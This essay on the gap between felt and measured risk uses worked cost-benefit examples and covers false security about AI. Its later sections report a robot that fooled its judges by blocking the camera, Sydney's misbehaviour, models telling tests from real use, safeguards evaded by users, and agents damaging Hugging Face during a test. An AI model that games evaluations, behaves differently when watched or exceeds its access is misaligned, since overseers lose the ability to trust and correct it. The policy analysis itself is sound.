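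When residents buy bottled water for $600, the benefit of a treatment plant is at least $600. When bottled water is too expensive, the plant's only benefit is relief from fear, worth perhaps $150 a year, and a $400 plant isn't worth building. The answer to Portney's question then lies between zero and $1 million. Giving residents information, at $50 each, would be better still if they believed it, but in Happyville they don't.

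Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* describes an objection from Dudley and Mannix, who defend consumers' right to judge their own welfare. They argue that a cost-benefit analysis should record what consumers think, not what a regulator believes they should think. Governments don't alter election results because they think voters are biased. The comparison with elections is weaker for Happyville, where the residents want less cancer and the plant won't reduce it, than for cases where the experts may be wrong or a regulator calls a preference a mistake because she doesn't share it.

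In *Fear Assessment* (2004), the legal scholar Matthew Adler argued that fear and anxiety harm people, much as physical illness does, and that agencies should put a price on them when weighing costs and benefits. Agencies would then also have to count the distress that a safety measure causes, for example when armed guards alarm passengers.

An agency that counted fear as a harm would have to avoid counting the same benefit twice. The $1,000 that Happyville's residents would pay covers both the cancer they expect to avoid and relief from worry. To value that relief alone, the agency would have to survey residents on what they would pay to stop worrying if their chance of cancer stayed the same. Counting fear as a harm would also give companies an incentive to frighten people about a competitor's product and then cite that fear as a reason to restrict it.

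### Mistakes or values

Cass Sunstein, who named probability neglect, argued in *Risk and Reason* (2002) and *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a democracy should respond to people's values but not to their factual errors, and that specialists should use cost-benefit analysis to help decide which risks to regulate. Such analysis makes officials consider how likely a harm is and what new risks a precaution creates. But in a 2003 article on terrorism, he wrote that governments should reduce even unjustified fear when the benefits exceed the costs, which is close to Adler's position.

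Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of *Laws of Fear*, that people judge a risk partly by what the activity means for the way of life they favour. People who value equality and distrust big business tend to see industrial pollution as dangerous, while those who prize individual enterprise tend to doubt it. If they are right, an agency that overrides public fears may be taking sides in a dispute about how to live while claiming only to correct mistakes.

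Sunstein answered that cultural outlooks often affect judgements about risk through ordinary errors. People who share an outlook listen mostly to one another and can all come to believe something false. A sincere value behind a false belief doesn't make that belief a good basis for policy.

One way to separate mistakes from values is to ask whether people would change their minds if they accepted the experts' numbers. Happyville's residents would, because cancer is their only worry. The teacher who told Pew that AI might stop children developing their own curiosity probably wouldn't, because estimates of accidents or fraud are irrelevant to her concern. A regulator can reasonably follow Sunstein in the first case and Kahan and his colleagues in the second.

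American opinion on AI fits neither account neatly. Between 2023 and 2026, Democrats and Republicans switched places on which party was more worried about AI, and deep values rarely change that fast. An agency that treated each swing as a sign of lasting values would have to rewrite its rules after every change of president.

### When reassurance pays

Bruce Schneier's term "security theatre" is usually a criticism, but in a 2007 essay he defended some of it, with an argument that applies only to people who feel less safe than they are. Hospitals were putting electronic bracelets on newborn babies to set off an alarm if someone carried one away. By his figures, a baby's chance of abduction was about one in 375,000. The bracelets mainly calmed parents, but he thought that was reason enough to use them because they were cheap. He also defended the tamper-resistant packaging that followed the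 1982 Tylenol poisonings in Chicago. A poisoner with a syringe could get past it, but it brought people's fear closer to the actual risk.

The general condition is that reassurance pays only if

value of fear removed > price + extra harm from relaxed precautions

In this invented example, two towns each have 100,000 bank customers, and each is considering a $200,000 campaign to reassure them about voice-cloning fraud. A year without fear is worth $20 to an anxious customer, and each fraud costs $10,000. The frightened town has 40,000 anxious customers even though fraud is rare there, while the complacent town has only 10,000 even though fraud is common. The campaign calms half the anxious customers in each town, and some customers then stop calling relatives back to check who they are speaking to.

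| | Frightened town | Complacent town |
|---|---|---|
| Fear removed | 20,000 × $20 = $400,000 | 5,000 × $20 = $100,000 |
| Price of campaign | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Extra fraud | 4 × $10,000 = $40,000 | 60 × $10,000 = $600,000 |
| Net result | Gain of $160,000 | Loss of $700,000 |

In the frightened town, the campaign would still pay for itself if it led to up to 19 extra frauds. In the complacent town, it would lose money even if it led to none, because people there have so little fear to remove.

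A frightening campaign could do more good in the complacent town. Suppose a warning there also costs $200,000, makes 20,000 people anxious and prevents 80 frauds. It saves $800,000, and its total cost is $600,000 with the anxiety valued at $400,000, so the town gains $200,000 even though people feel worse. A policymaker who judged the two campaigns only by how secure people felt would choose the wrong one for that town.

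### Conditions under which the gap matters

The same calculation helps show when a gap between feeling and risk needs a response. The direction of the gap affects how much fear there is to remove and how much harm relaxed precautions could do. A false sense of security is usually worse when the danger is serious, but excessive fear can also cause deaths, as it did when Americans drove instead of flying after the September 2001 attacks.

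If people don't act on their feelings about risk, the only harm is the distress those feelings cause. The gap between feelings and measured risk becomes a larger problem when it leads people to change their precautions or demand different rules. The evidence that this happens with AI is mixed. People who see AI as risky prefer safety-oriented rules more strongly, but few voters ranked AI among their most important issues in spring 2026, though its salience rose quickly that autumn.

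Reassurance can also take money or staff away from measures that reduce risk more. In the earlier budget example, a moderate shift towards visible measures reduced protection only slightly, but a large shift reduced it by a fifth. Measures that both reassure people and reduce risk avoid this problem. England's reassurance policing, for example, seems to have reduced crime as well as one kind of fear.

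It also matters whether a government can undo the harm. California took Cruise's robotaxis off the road within weeks, so a mistaken belief that they were safe could do only so much damage. Suppose instead that a strict rule on AI would cost $1 billion in lost benefits before the government repealed it. There is a 90% chance that the fear behind the rule is baseless. If it isn't, doing nothing leaves a 1% chance of a permanent loss worth $2 trillion, which the rule would prevent. The rule costs $1 billion whether or not the fear is baseless, while the expected cost of doing nothing is

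0.1 × 0.01 × $2 trillion = $2 billion

The rule is the better choice, even though the fear is probably baseless. But strict rules can also do permanent harm if patients die waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped find, or if a government keeps emergency powers after the emergency ends.

Finally, reassurance may fail once people learn how it works. A parent who reads that abductions are extremely rare has even less reason to worry about the bracelet's limits, but a customer who learns that a "safe AI" badge required no testing has reason to doubt later badges, including honest ones. Distrust can be expensive. If Happyville's residents believed their Director, the town wouldn't need a plant costing $400,000 a year.

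Salanié and Treich (2005) suggest in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism* that a lack of credibility may explain why authorities fail to end disagreements about risk. Officials can test a planned measure by asking whether it would still reassure people who knew exactly what it does.

### False security about AI

Alignment is the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) supports work on alignment but warns that it can create a false sense of security, both in society generally and among the people who decide whether to release a system, such as company executives and regulators. A dangerous gap between feeling and risk can therefore exist among these decision-makers even if the public is worried.

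People can feel safer than they are when a system looks more aligned than it is. In a 2017 experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so it seemed to the people judging it to have succeeded. Safeguards against misuse can also mislead. Executives may believe that they block dangerous requests until users find an unexpected way around them.

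A technique may also work on today's models but fail on more capable ones. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, whose misbehaviour became widely known in 2023. Microsoft could apparently have made Sydney less blatantly misaligned with an existing method, training it on people's ratings of its answers. Guest and colleagues suggest that the failure may have been good for the world, because it did little harm and made more people aware of the alignment problem.

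That may be true of Sydney, but leaving known faults in place to keep people alert would be a poor general policy. A company that did this would harm its own users, and its reputation would suffer if they found out. Guest and colleagues make the less drastic recommendation that developers say clearly when their method reduces the risk from current models but may not work on later ones.

Companies may also do alignment work mainly to look responsible, which Guest and colleagues call "safety-washing". This is harder to detect for AI than for many products because the same work can make a model both safer and more useful. Guest and colleagues want outside experts to assess companies' claims and publish the results.

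In 2023 they described deliberate deception by a misaligned model as hypothetical, because existing systems seemed incapable of sophisticated deception. Models have since become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. That doesn't prove that any model has kept harmful aims hidden from its developer, but it strengthens their case for keeping releases reversible. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it after discovering a fault, but not once other people have copies of the weights.

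Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which making a system safer increases the total danger because the developer then decides to release it. The following numbers are invented. A release would earn the developer $2 billion and be worth $4 billion to society, including the developer. A catastrophe would cost society $100 billion, of which the developer would bear $5 billion. If p is the chance of a catastrophe,

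the developer gains if 5p < 2, so p < 40%

society gains if 100p < 4, so p < 4%

At a risk of 50%, the developer does not release the system. If alignment work cuts the risk to 20%, the developer releases it, and society's expected net loss is $16 billion ($20 billion in expected harm minus the $4 billion benefit). If further work cut the risk to 3%, society would have an expected net gain of $1 billion.

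Everyone in this example has judged the risk correctly, but most of the damage would fall on people other than the developer, so better information wouldn't solve the problem. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a regulator block a release. False security makes the valley wider, because even a developer who cared about everyone's losses would release a system with a true risk of 20% if she believed the risk was 3%.

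### Fear that leads to the wrong rules

Excessive fear of AI can also do harm. Most Americans are uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI for tasks like diagnosis. A woman whose general fear of AI led her to refuse a well-tested system, such as the one in the Swedish breast-screening trial, might miss a chance of early treatment. The trial's results would justify reassuring her about that system, but the same reassurance about an untested system would create a false sense of security.

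*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) warns more broadly against excessive precautions. In this essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. If they are right, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies could concentrate power and leave society dependent on a small number of systems. They favour policies that reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

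The essay argues against a prediction about AI, not against fear itself, and a calm official could make the same mistaken prediction. Most frightened people also don't want the most drastic measures. In Quinnipiac's September poll, more people wanted AI companies to slow down than to stop. The essay is therefore a stronger argument against particular rules than against responding to public concern at all.

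Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on the view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, so that slow adoption gives society time to adapt. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against relying on this, because OpenAI's agents did real damage during a test. The incident shows that harm can come before ordinary customers adopt a system, though it doesn't show that AI is beyond human control. Better defences against cyberattacks and more complete records of incidents would be useful whether or not the argument is right.

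The hardest case is a catastrophe whose probability experts dispute, because nobody can be sure which way the gap runs. Suppose a campaign calmed 100 million people about AI and the relief was worth $20 to each, or $2 billion in total. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the campaign would do more harm than good if it weakened precautions enough to raise the chance of one by more than

$2 billion / $10 trillion = 0.02 percentage points

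Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by several percentage points. That is hundreds of times the reduction the campaign would need to pass this test, so the estimates can't show whether it would. The same uncertainty applies to strict rules. A rule that cost $100 billion in lost benefits would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point to pay for itself, and no existing test of AI systems could confirm a reduction that large.
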